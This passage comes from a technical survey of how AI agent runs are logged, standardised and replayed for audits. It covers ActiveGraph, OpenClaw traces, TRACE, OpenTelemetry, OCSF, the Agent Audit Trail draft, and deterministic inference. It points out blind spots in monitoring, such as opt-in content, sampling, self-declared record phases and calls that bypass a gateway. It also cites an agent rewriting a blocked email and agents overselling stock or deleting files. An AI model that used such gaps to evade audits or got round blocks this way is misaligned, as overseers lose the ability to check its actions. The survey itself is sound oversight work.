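and anyone with S₀ and the complete list can work out the state at any point. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, built an agent system, ActiveGraph, entirely on this principle. Each event has a number, a type, its content, a time, the component that produced it and, where there is one, a pointer to the event that caused it. A demonstration run that researched three companies produced 671 events, from which a reader can trace a claim in the final memo back to the model call that produced it.

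A simple calculation shows the trade-off between event sourcing and snapshots, which Nakajima does not measure. Suppose an agent's memory takes up 1 MB and changes 1,000 times, by 1 KB each time. Saving a snapshot after every change takes about 1,000 MB, while event sourcing takes about 2 MB for a starting copy and a list of changes. To see the memory after change 950, an auditor opens one snapshot or applies 950 changes to the starting copy. Reading slows down as the list grows, and ActiveGraph has no intermediate copies yet, so it would have to process a million-event run in full. In this example, adding a snapshot every 100 changes would bring the total to about 12 MB and leave at most 99 changes to apply.

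If a snapshot is missing, the auditor loses one moment, but if an event is missing, every later state may be wrong until another change overwrites the same item. In the airline case, suppose an administrator deleted note 31 on 20 March and the log lost that event. The rebuilt memory would still contain the note on 24 March, and the auditor would blame a note that the agent could no longer retrieve. Consecutive event numbers would reveal the gap, and a later snapshot would show that the note had gone. Snapshots alone do not capture a note that someone writes and deletes between two copies, or show who made a change. Most operators would probably do best with an event list plus occasional snapshots.

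Event sourcing also requires every change to go through the log. This is easy in a system designed for it, but many agents keep their memory in ordinary files that users can edit directly. The log also remains in use after the software that wrote it has been replaced, so a developer who changes the event format has to keep the old events readable.

### What OpenClaw left on disk

Gruber and Hilgert tested how much state an investigator could recover from an agent whose developers had not designed it for that purpose. They copied the disk of a virtual Linux machine before and after each action, such as installing OpenClaw, sending a voice message or starting a sub-agent. A script compared consecutive copies and listed every file that had appeared, vanished or changed in name, content or timestamp. Gruber and Hilgert then filtered out changes caused by the operating system's background activity,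 opened the remaining files and compared their contents with what they had entered.

Most of the traces were in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home directory. The session transcripts were the richest source, containing the messages, the tool calls with their results, and any reasoning the model provider had returned. Gruber and Hilgert sorted the traces into five "planes", each covering a different aspect of the agent.

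| Plane | Main traces | What an investigator could establish | What remained uncertain or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text and model changes in transcripts | Which model ran and, often, a summary of its reasoning | The full reasoning, where the provider withheld it |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, dated backups, persona files, credentials | Roughly which settings applied at a given time | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
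| Knowledge and recall | Daily notes, long-term memory file, user profile, search index | What the agent had saved, and some earlier versions | The exact context at each model call |
| Communication and I/O | Messages, attachments, channel settings | What the user wrote, when and usually through which channel | Sender details on some channels |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, job histories, sub-agent records | What the agent did and whether a schedule had triggered it | Why it chose that action over another |

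The most serious gap was the missing context. OpenClaw sometimes kept a list of the files it had added to the context, but the list could disappear or describe only the latest state. Gruber and Hilgert could recover earlier versions of a memory file from the agent's reads and edits in the transcript. This amounts to event sourcing with an incomplete list of events, because the transcript didn't record changes the user made directly to the file. If the airline assistant had run on OpenClaw, an investigator would probably have found note 31 and the two tool calls, but might have had to infer that the note was in the context between those calls.

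A sub-agent's transcript could also mislead an investigator, because it records the parent agent's instructions under the role "user", as if a person had typed them. The investigator has to follow the session identifier back to the parent before attributing the request to anyone. OpenClaw's separate list of sub-agents could help, but by default OpenClaw deleted each entry an hour after creating it. The transcripts often survived longer, and when a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript file.

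Gruber and Hilgert then tried to trace each significant action to its origin. They propose labeling each one as directly instructed, inferred from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The last label is necessary because even a full set of inputs does not guarantee a single explanation.

The OpenClaw study checked its five planes against published lists of traces from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for teams of agents, and the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific trace fitted, though two lists are a weak test of categories this broad. The comparison was more useful for showing that the earlier AutoGen investigators had not considered reasoning traces as evidence and had recovered no structured record of tool calls. The OpenClaw study examined only what was on disk and covered one version of rapidly changing software, so the file locations may already be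 out of date.

### Recording the context as it forms

Saving the context during a run is easier than rebuilding it afterwards. Hagar's TRACE, a tool for experiments on agents, saves it from inside the harness. TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source harness that OpenClaw has also used as its runtime. Pi lets add-on programs run at fixed points in the loop, including just before each model call and after the harness has put the request into the provider's format. TRACE's logger is one of these add-ons, and the harness does not expose it to the agent, so the logging should not influence the run.

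TRACE logs four stages in the life of each memory. In the airline case, they would look like this:

- Selection: the harness picks note 31 for Bob's request.
- Rendering: it turns the note into the line "Your airline login", without Alice's name.
- Injection: it places that line in the context, for example in a hidden message before Bob's.
- Modification: the agent or harness changes the note, if either does.

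With these entries, a reader could tell a retrieval fault from a wording fault, which might not be possible from the final context alone. TRACE also saves the complete context, the request as sent to the provider, all tool definitions and calls, changes to files in the workspace, and both model names.

Hagar used it to test whether a single remembered sentence could change an agent's answers. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The same ten search results were available for each question, whatever the memory contained. When the memory included a sentence saying that the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three sources cited 33 to 39 percentage points more often than with no memory. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect. An auditor who had only the question, the search results and the answer could not have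 identified the memory as the cause.

The experiment was simpler than ordinary use and did not test the logger on memories that build up and change over months. Each run began in a fresh session with at most one memory, which the agent could not edit, and Hagar had switched compaction off. TRACE also records only what the harness sends and receives, so it misses any instructions that a provider adds on its own server, as OpenAI does with Codex.

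## Common data formats for agent records

TRACE, ActiveGraph and OpenClaw each store records in a format of their own. This matters little to an operator with one agent, but a company may use agents from several vendors and pass one task between them. Suppose the email agent from the earlier example hands the sending to another vendor's agent, and the two logs contain these lines (invented for illustration):

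```
vendor A   step=handoff        to=mail-agent   ok=true   run=r-118
vendor B   action=send_email   status=0                  session=9f2c
```

Vendors name their log fields differently, so a security team that wants an alert for every email an agent sends needs a separate rule for each vendor. The team also can't link a session to the run that handed it the work. A shared format solves these problems by standardizing the field names and giving both records a common identifier.

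The main candidates for a common record format are OpenTelemetry's conventions, which engineers use; the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which security teams use; and the Agent Audit Trail, a proposal aimed at auditors.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A semantic convention is an agreement on what to call an operation and its details. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry's group for generative AI began in April 2024 with the narrow aim of standardizing names for the model, token usage and latency of a model call. The conventions now cover agents as well.

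| Span | What it covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` and similar | One model call | Provider, model requested, model that replied, settings, token counts |
| `invoke_agent` | One invocation of an agent | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | Workflow's name |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name, type and description; call ID |
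| `retrieval` | One search of a data source | Data source's ID |

Part of the email run might produce this trace:

```
invoke_workflow customer_support
  invoke_agent email_agent
    chat                          requests the customer record
    execute_tool query_customer
    chat                          requests the email with text B
    execute_tool send_email
```

Each span records the run's trace ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent (the span above it), so software can rebuild the tree even if the spans arrive out of order. Here the parent of `send_email` is the agent, not the model call that requested the email. To link the tool call to that model call, a reader has to find the tool call's ID in the model's output. Most traces don't include that output because the conventions leave out message content by default.

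OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each attribute a level: required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. For a successful tool call, the only required attribute is the operation name, `execute_tool`. The tool's name is recommended, and its arguments and result are opt-in, as are the messages, system instructions and tool definitions of a model call. A vendor can therefore follow the conventions without recording the recipient or text of an email its agent sent. OpenTelemetry makes this content opt-in because it is often large and sensitive, costs money to store and may need stricter access rules than the rest of the trace.

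An operator that wants the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments. It can also store the content elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. The document still lists a common format for those references as future work, so if two vendors follow this advice, an auditor may need different software to find each one's emails. The conventions also allow operators to keep only a sample of their traces, which many do to save money, so an auditor needs to know the sampling rule before treating a missing span as evidence that nothing happened.

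Products that share field names may still fill them with different values. One product may call its tool `send_email` and another `gmail.send`, so a rule that searches for one name misses the other. The instrumentation, which is the code that produces the spans, may record the wrong provider because many companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Frameworks also differ in how they group agents. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, CrewAI should report a workflow span because it treats a crew of agents as a separate thing, while ADK should report only agent spans because its coordinator is itself an agent. An analyst who searches for workflows will therefore find the crews and miss similar teams built with ADK.

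### Current status

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* was marked "Development", meaning that names and structure could still change. A few attributes borrowed from the general conventions, such as the error type and server address, were already stable. By September the project had replaced the page with a notice titled *Moved*, which sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI. In August, TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, described that repository as still in Development and warned users not to assume the names had settled.

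In April, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had a single span for invoking an agent and none for workflows. Within months, OpenTelemetry added a workflow span and split agent invocation into two spans, one for remote agents and one for agents that run inside the same program. The remote span no longer lists the model that replied, so a detection rule that reads the model's name from that span would find nothing in traces that follow the new text. The rule would have to use the individual model calls instead.

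Vendors have adopted the conventions anyway. In October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its platform (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). The beta covers direct calls to Claude models, agents that Anthropic hosts and programs built with its software development kits.

### Carrying a trace from agent to tool

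Many agents connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol in which the agent's software is the client and the tool runs on a server. The server may belong to another company, so the two sides write separate records. OpenTelemetry has conventions for both sets of records and links them by sending the trace's identifiers with the request.

1. The agent's software starts a span for the tool call.
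2. It adds the trace ID and that span's ID to the request. The usual form is one line of text, such as `00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e9d52b8f346-3fa9c2d17b604e85-01`, where the long part identifies the trace and the next part the span. Ordinary web requests carry it in a header, and MCP messages in a metadata field.
3. The server reads the line and starts its own span, with the same trace ID and the agent's span as parent.
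4. Both sides export their spans, and whoever receives both can assemble one tree.

The same method works between two agents. In the opening example, vendor B's line would include the trace ID from vendor A, so the analyst could see that one run had led to the other. If the server ignores the identifiers, its span starts a new trace, and the analyst can only match the records by time and content. The identifiers also can't be used to prove authority, because any program that has seen a trace ID can copy it, and one trace can contain actions under two different delegations, as Mishra and Sharad's example showed.

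Joining the records can introduce errors. OpenTelemetry permits both general tool instrumentation and MCP instrumentation to record the same call, so a rule that counts emails may count one email twice.

Another approach is to record calls at a gateway they pass through. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that writes a span for every model call and MCP tool call it handles and nests those spans under the ones from the agent's own software. The product also records the identity behind each tool call and whether the call completed, failed or was denied by policy. This is the vendor's account of a product still in preview. A gateway also can't record calls that bypass it.

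### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for records that serve as evidence, whereas OpenTelemetry's conventions describe operations. Each record is a JSON object, which is text made up of named fields, and must include twelve specific fields.

| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Place in the log | `record_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` |
| Session and timing | `session_id`, `timestamp`, `record_phase` |
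| Agent | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` |
| Action | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` |

The trust level, from L0 to L4, indicates how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity. `prev_hash` links the records into a hash chain, which makes later edits detectable. Despite its name, `parent_record_id` always points to the previous record in the session, so it shows the order of events but not their causes. The chain must not branch. If an agent works on two things in parallel, each path needs its own session, and the record that started the second path must refer to that path's session, although the draft defines no field for this reference.

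The first version, from March 2026, did not specify when a record had to be written, so an operator could conform fully by logging a blocked action afterwards, without any evidence that a check had come first. The August version adds `record_phase`, which shows whether the record dates from before, during or after the action. Operators must now write a record beforehand for any decision to deny an action or pass it to a human. In systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email, also needs a record beforehand and another for the result. An authorisation record with no matching result record leaves the same doubt as a lone "before" entry in Yu's design.

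However, the field is only a declaration by whoever wrote the record, and Sharif's own example shows how easily it can be wrong. In a payment run, the record of a sanctions check is labelled "pre_execution" but gives a duration of 145 milliseconds, which is exactly how long the response took to arrive. Nobody could have known that duration before the check ran. The draft's validator checks wouldn't catch this, because they test only whether the phase is allowed for that type of action and outcome. The draft recommends that a component other than the agent write the records from level L2 upwards, and suggests timestamps from an outside authority.

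The meaning of "success" also depends on the record's phase. In a record from before the action, it means that the agent had permission to proceed, and in a later one it means that the action worked. A search for successful emails that ignores the phase would include some that were never sent.

When the outcome is "denied", an optional field can list the reasons. The draft defines nine codes, including a missing permission, a revoked agent, a replayed request and a match on a sanctions list. None covers objectionable content, so the operator would have to invent a code for the block on the first email, which contained an account number. The draft allows custom codes, but a rule written for one operator's codes won't work on another's.

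Records must not contain raw inputs or outputs. They hold hashes instead, which are short values calculated from the text. If the operator has kept the original text elsewhere, an auditor can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can read the text from the record.

The draft has no official standing. The tracker of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, listed Sharif's first version in June 2026 as an individual draft with no publication stream or intended status. The August version gives "Standards Track" as its goal, but that is the author's wish, and the file name still has the form of an individual submission. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF's notice permits citing one only as work in progress. The document also claims to match several other standards, including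 prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on system lifecycles, but that standard is about logging.

### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

AWS, Splunk and other companies launched OCSF in 2022 so that security tools could exchange events without a separate translation for each product. It sorts events into numbered classes, such as logins, file changes and calls to a program's interface (API Activity). Each class has a set of activities, and the two numbers combine into one code for the type of event. API Activity is class 6003 and "create" is activity 1, so creating something through an interface has the code

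6003 × 100 + 1 = 600301

A rule can search for an event's class code regardless of which product produced the event. The code goes further than OpenTelemetry's shared field names because it identifies the kind of event. An agent's actions can appear in the same class as a person's, so a SOC's existing rules may apply to both. An analyst can write a rule for agents alone only if the event identifies the actor as an agent.

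OCSF can also extend existing classes through profiles, which are optional groups of fields. By late 2025 it had a profile for AI operations, with fields for the model and the exchange of messages with it. The schema keeps changing, and a SIEM may support only an older version, so operators should check which AI fields their tools accept.

### One email in each format

Take the last step of the email example, in which the agent sends text B after Omar has approved it. An OpenTelemetry span might contain the following (all three encodings are shortened and use invented values):

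```
trace_id                     7c1e...f346
span_id                      3fa9...4e85
parent_span_id               b20d...91c7   (invoke_agent email_agent)
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             send_email
gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_7
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   recipient, text B        (opt-in)
gen_ai.tool.call.result      accepted by mail server  (opt-in)
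```

In the Agent Audit Trail, the record of the completed call refers back to an earlier one that authorised it:

```
record_id          rec-12             session_id      ses-4
parent_record_id   rec-11             prev_hash       91be...
timestamp          10:42:07Z          record_phase    post_execution
agent_id           urn:agent:email    agent_version   2.1.0
trust_level        L2                 action_type     tool_call
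outcome            success
action_detail      tool_name: send_email
                   parameters_hash: 5d0c...
                   authorization_record_id: rec-11
```

And in OCSF, using the general API Activity class:

```
class_uid                  6003 (API Activity)
activity_id                1 (Create)
type_uid                   600301
time                       10:42:07Z
status_id                  1 (Success)
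actor.user.name            svc-email-agent
api.operation              send_email
metadata.correlation_uid   7c1e...f346
```

The table compares what an auditor could learn from each format's standard fields, including related records in the same log.

| Question | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail | OCSF (API Activity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was done? | Tool and timing; recipient and text only if the operator opted in | Tool and outcome; recipient and text only as a hash | Operation and outcome; details depend on the product |
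| For whom? | Agent and conversation, but not Dana | Agent, but not Dana | The account used, which may be the agent's own |
| Under which approval? | No field | The authorising record and its policy; Omar only through an optional field for human intervention | Room for an authorisation decision and policy, but not for Omar's review |
| From which memory? | IDs of retrieved documents, if the operator opted in; no owner or version | At most a hash of the input | No dedicated field |

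None of the three would settle the complaint about the email by itself. One of the company's rules required the approver to be someone other than the person who set the task. An auditor needs both names to check this, but neither OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions nor the audit draft has a field for the person who set the task. Nian and colleagues' result on missing fields implies that the rule is undecidable for every email unless the operator adds that field. Both formats permit additions, but if every operator chooses its own name for the field, outsiders will again have to translate each log separately.

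An operator can also use the formats together by linking them with a shared trace ID. The OCSF event above includes the ID in its correlation field, and the audit record can include it as an extra detail. An analyst who receives an OCSF alert could then open the full trace, and an auditor could move from the authorisation to the text of the email, if the operator had kept that text.

### The risk of fixing a schema too early

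A schema fixed now may lock in practices that later prove poor. OpenTelemetry's history partly supports this worry. If regulators had made its original conventions compulsory in 2024, vendors would have had to report token counts and latency, which engineers wanted, but would have had no standard way to record tool calls and workflows.

Schemas can have versions, and TrueFoundry recommends adopting OpenTelemetry's conventions with attention to the version in use. Old records can be converted to a new version if they contain the information it needs. For example, OpenTelemetry renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a program can convert one into the other. When the project split agent invocation into a remote and a local span, old records could still be converted if they included where the agent ran. But if a future version adds a field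 for the human approver, no program can fill it in for emails that agents sent this year unless the approver was recorded at the time. An operator that expects to need approval records should therefore start keeping them now under its own field name, and convert them once a standard name exists.

Readers also have to know which version of a format a record follows. OCSF events include the version, and OpenTelemetry data can include the address of its schema. The Agent Audit Trail has no field for the format version (`agent_version` is the version of the agent's software). A record in its March format lacks `record_phase`, so software written for the August format would treat it as faulty.

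Old and new versions can coexist for a long time. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names unless the user asks for the new ones. This protects existing dashboards and rules, but two up-to-date products may name the same field differently. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), a vendor's guide to the program that receives and forwards such data, therefore includes a step that converts the different schemas into one.

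The instrumentation also needs updating whenever the conventions or a framework change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), covering each new framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work. Engineers review the code, and a program called Weaver checks the resulting data against the conventions.

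The benefits of a shared format seem to outweigh these drawbacks. Companies are already deploying agents, and without a shared format each vendor's own practices become fixed. Early publication also exposes mistakes. Sharif credits the rule on recording before execution to developers who had built working software on the March draft and found that its records could not prove a check had come before the action. The objection is stronger against a law that prescribes one version of a schema, because amending a law usually takes longer than revising a draft.

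## Replaying a recorded run

An engineer with a good record of the email agent's run can rerun parts of the run as well as read the record. "Replay" can refer to several procedures, which support different conclusions.

In playback, the engineer steps through the past run using the stored model outputs and tool results, without any live calls. In re-execution, the agent runs again from the same starting point with live model calls. In a fork, the engineer plays the run back to a chosen step, changes one thing and continues live from there.

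| Method | Question it can answer about the email | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | What had the agent read when it turned text A into text B? | Whether it would do so again |
| Re-execution | Can the agent still rework a blocked email? | What happened in the original run |
| Fork | What does the agent do if the block message tells it to ask Omar? | Whether the change or ordinary variation caused a different result |

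Playback reproduces the rewritten email every time, even if the model would rewrite a blocked email in only one run out of a hundred. If the agent stops after the block during re-execution, that does not show that it stopped in the original run. Re-execution requires the engineer to restore the agent's state and the model's settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the sampling settings the operator requested and those the software sent.

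### Playback in an event-sourced system

Nakajima's ActiveGraph, which stores a run as a list of events, uses the same list for playback. An ActiveGraph agent is a set of functions that react to new events, and some of them call a model. If the email agent ran on it, playback would go like this:

1. The runtime (the software that runs the agent) reads the first event, Dana's request, which triggers the function that prepares a model call.
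2. If the function needs the time, it takes the timestamp stored in the event. If it needs a new identifier, it gets one from a generator that produces the same sequence each time.
3. The runtime calculates a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It finds the stored response with the same hash and returns it without contacting the model.
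4. The response asks for a database query. The runtime looks up the stored result by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments.
5. The functions produce new events from these results. In strict mode, the runtime compares each new event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first that differs.

This works only if the functions always do the same thing with the same input. Nakajima calls the necessary rules a determinism contract. A function may not read the clock, draw random numbers or create its own identifiers. It may reach the outside world only through the runtime's model and tool calls, and it may not depend on shared variables that change between calls. If a function puts the current time into the prompt, the original run works normally, but strict playback fails because the request no longer matches the record. The error message shows the first event that differs,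 so the programmer knows where to look.

Nothing enforces the contract when the programmer writes the function or when ActiveGraph loads a run in its default mode, permissive replay. This mode restores the events from the log and makes a fresh call if an edited prompt has no matching stored response. A function that reads the clock can pass permissive replay but fail strict replay.

A successful strict replay proves only that the software around the model takes the same steps when it receives the same responses. Nakajima describes such a replay as proof that a run is reproducible, but accepts this limit and does not claim that a live run of the agent would repeat.

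Looking up responses by hash also has a weakness, because identical requests can receive different responses. An agent may ask twice whether Omar has approved an email and receive "pending" first and "approved" later. The hash alone cannot determine which answer to return. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) instead numbers the calls to each function, so the third call receives the third stored result. The system stops if new code calls a function more or fewer times than the record shows. It would not detect code that sends the email before scanning it instead of afterwards, because each function's count stays the same.

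### Tools with side effects

An email tool changes something outside the agent, so playback must not run it. Instead, the runtime returns the stored result, "accepted by mail server", and the agent's code continues as before without sending the customer another email.

This protection works only if the log contains a matching call. In a fork, the agent may write a third version of the email, which has no result in the log. As *Replayable Financial Agents* points out, a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks for something else, so the system needs a rule for unmatched calls. The system can stop, return an error, use a test mail server or send the email for real. Under ActiveGraph's permissive rule, the new email could reach the customer. Chawla and Koul advise using a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whenever a destructive tool runs live. Chronicle records only the calls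 that developers mark, so any call they forget to mark also runs live during replay.

A stored result reproduces the tool's reply but not its side effects. If the tool sent an email in the original run, the email won't be in the sent-mail folder after playback, so any unmarked code that checks the real folder will behave differently.

### What NovaFabric offers

NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agents, requires explicit permission for live tool calls during replay. The paper *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes the October 2026 version and labels its features by maturity.

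| Mode | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Opens the record for reading | Works today |
| Semantic | Scores the recorded responses by similarity of wording | Works today |
| Exact | Checks for a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call | Works today |
| Mocked | Runs the recorded command again with stored responses from the model and MCP tools | Works today |
| Intervention | Runs it again with something replaced | Experimental |

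Some of the mode names are misleading, since exact mode doesn't repeat anything and semantic mode doesn't compare meanings. Mocked mode is the closest to playback in ActiveGraph. By default, it fails if a model call has no stored response, if a tool call doesn't match the record, or if a stored response is left unused at the end. The last check catches an agent that skips a step. In intervention mode, a replaced model response reaches the running program, but a replaced tool result changes only the new record, so the mode can't yet show how an agent would have reacted to a different search result.

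NovaFabric sorts tools into classes by the damage they could do, from read-only tools to those with external side effects. A call without a stored result runs live only if the operator has allowed its tool's class. Every MCP call falls in the "unknown" class, which needs its own permission. If the operator chooses to continue after a mismatch, a call through a model interface that NovaFabric does not support goes to the real provider.

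Replaying stored results is less mature for tools outside MCP. NovaFabric has experimental support for Python functions that a developer has declared as tools, and for tools in Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Support for LangChain, LangGraph, Pydantic AI, LlamaIndex and CrewAI is planned. At the default recording level, NovaFabric keeps hashes of these tools' results, and replay cannot use a hash in place of a result. It also reports network connections during replay without blocking them, so code it does not recognise as a tool could still send an email. This information comes from NovaFabric's developer, who has not yet repeated his earlier evaluation for the new tool replay.

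### Forking a run to test a fix

Playback cannot test a repaired tool, because it returns the stored result instead of running the tool. In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a user wants to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then adds a limit to the trading tool, but in full playback the sale still appears to go through.

Chronicle therefore lets any chosen set of calls run live. In this case, it passes the model's recorded first response, which contains the mistaken order for 1,000 shares, to the new version of the tool. The tool and the model call after it run live. Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, whereas tests that replayed every call from the record failed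 on both.

They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests with live tools detected 51 of these changes, and the tests without live tools detected none. Another 110 had no effect on the one input each recording contains, so no test based on these recordings could detect them. The remaining 31 altered details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the harmful action. All six incidents were three-step runs with simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it would handle a long run with a real model.

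A fork also needs the outside world as it was at the chosen step. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well this can be done in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps used in the airline-login research. They took 71 failed runs and executed the agents' recorded code again in fresh copies of the apps, without calling a model. How many runs they reproduced depended on what they compared:

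| What had to match | Ordinary settings | Random generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches under ordinary settings were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the strictest comparison, the first difference was the printed expiry of a login token. Of those 25, 24 ended with the right database changes and test result, and one ran out of computing time. The other four runs printed the same text as the originals but left different data in the phone app. A live model might have reacted to a changed expiry message, which this experiment could not show.

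Even two copies that pass the strictest comparison may not be interchangeable. In one run, the agent had logged in 20 times. The copy with ordinary settings issued 20 different login tokens, while the other issued the same token each time. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first. This worked in the copy with 20 tokens but failed in the other, because the logout had cancelled its only token. If an engineer forked the run at that point, the result could depend on a difference none of the checks covered.

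### Why temperature zero is not enough

Re-executing a run adds variation because the model can respond differently to the same request. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same request often produces different text.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

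(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, each 4 disappears in rounding. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to affect the result. If two tokens have almost the same probability, such a difference can change which one ranks first.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the same request can give different results mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, the graphics chip (GPU) can give each long sum to a single processor core. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add up the partial results. The order of the additions therefore depends on how busy the server is. The unpredictable order in which GPU processors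 finish is a common explanation but not the main reason, since the same matrix multiplication gives identical results on a GPU 1,000 times in a row. The server is deterministic if someone specifies all the requests in the batch, but a user controls only one of them.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

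The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that run calculations on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. A separate speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to produce 1,000 short texts. This took 26 seconds with standard settings, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel, about 62% longer than with standard settings.

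### Deterministic modes since 2025

The two main open-source engines for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's deterministic mode later the same month. In one set of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so outputs can be repeated above temperature zero. It was 34% slower on average with the two faster of its three attention methods. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, and lists the supported hardware and tested models.

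Later measurements show that the slowdown depends heavily on the workload. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, the slower kernels had to process the whole batch and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found reductions of up to 74%. It proposes keeping most of the standard kernels and padding batches to a fixed shape, since these kernels usually give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape.

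In tests on four GPUs, Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) found that each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal with SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long with vLLM's. With their own system, Detent, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that variation arises when the engine switches between kernels or their settings as the batch changes. Detent fixes the values that determine those choices before the server starts. The variation can affect answers as well as wording. In the same paper, changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed its answer to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems.

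A deterministic mode may also fail to cover everything a server does. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores a model gives every possible next token when they varied the batch, split prompts into pieces and reused stored calculations from earlier requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations and one of the two SGLang configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches under every kind of variation. Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug, because Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models and a small difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged. An operator that plans to rely on exact re-execution should test it with its own model and settings.

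### How small differences add up

An agent makes many model calls, so even rare differences matter. Let p be the probability that a step comes out as before, given that all the earlier steps did. If p is the same for each of n steps, then

P(whole path repeats) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 50, the chance of repeating the whole path is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 200 steps, it falls to about 13%. To repeat a 50-step path 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat with a probability of about 0.999.

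The Feynman experiment shows the same effect within a single answer. The most common text made up 7.8% of the answers, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.9975 per token over 1,000 tokens. An agent may take a different path, such as reading two files in the opposite order, and still reach the same result. Estimating how often the result repeats requires re-running the agent many times.

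### Hosted models

An operator can use deterministic modes only if it runs the model itself or its provider offers them. A customer of a hosted model does not control the kernels or the batch. It can send a seed if the provider accepts one, but *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a seed does not guarantee the same output.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the provider may also change a model's weights and routing without notice, and treats a later run of the same prompt as a new experiment. If a re-execution in December differs from a run in October, the operator may be unable to tell whether the model has changed or the same model has produced a different output. Once the provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can re-execute the run on it. The operator can still play back the stored responses, or re-execute the run on a newer model to learn how that model behaves.

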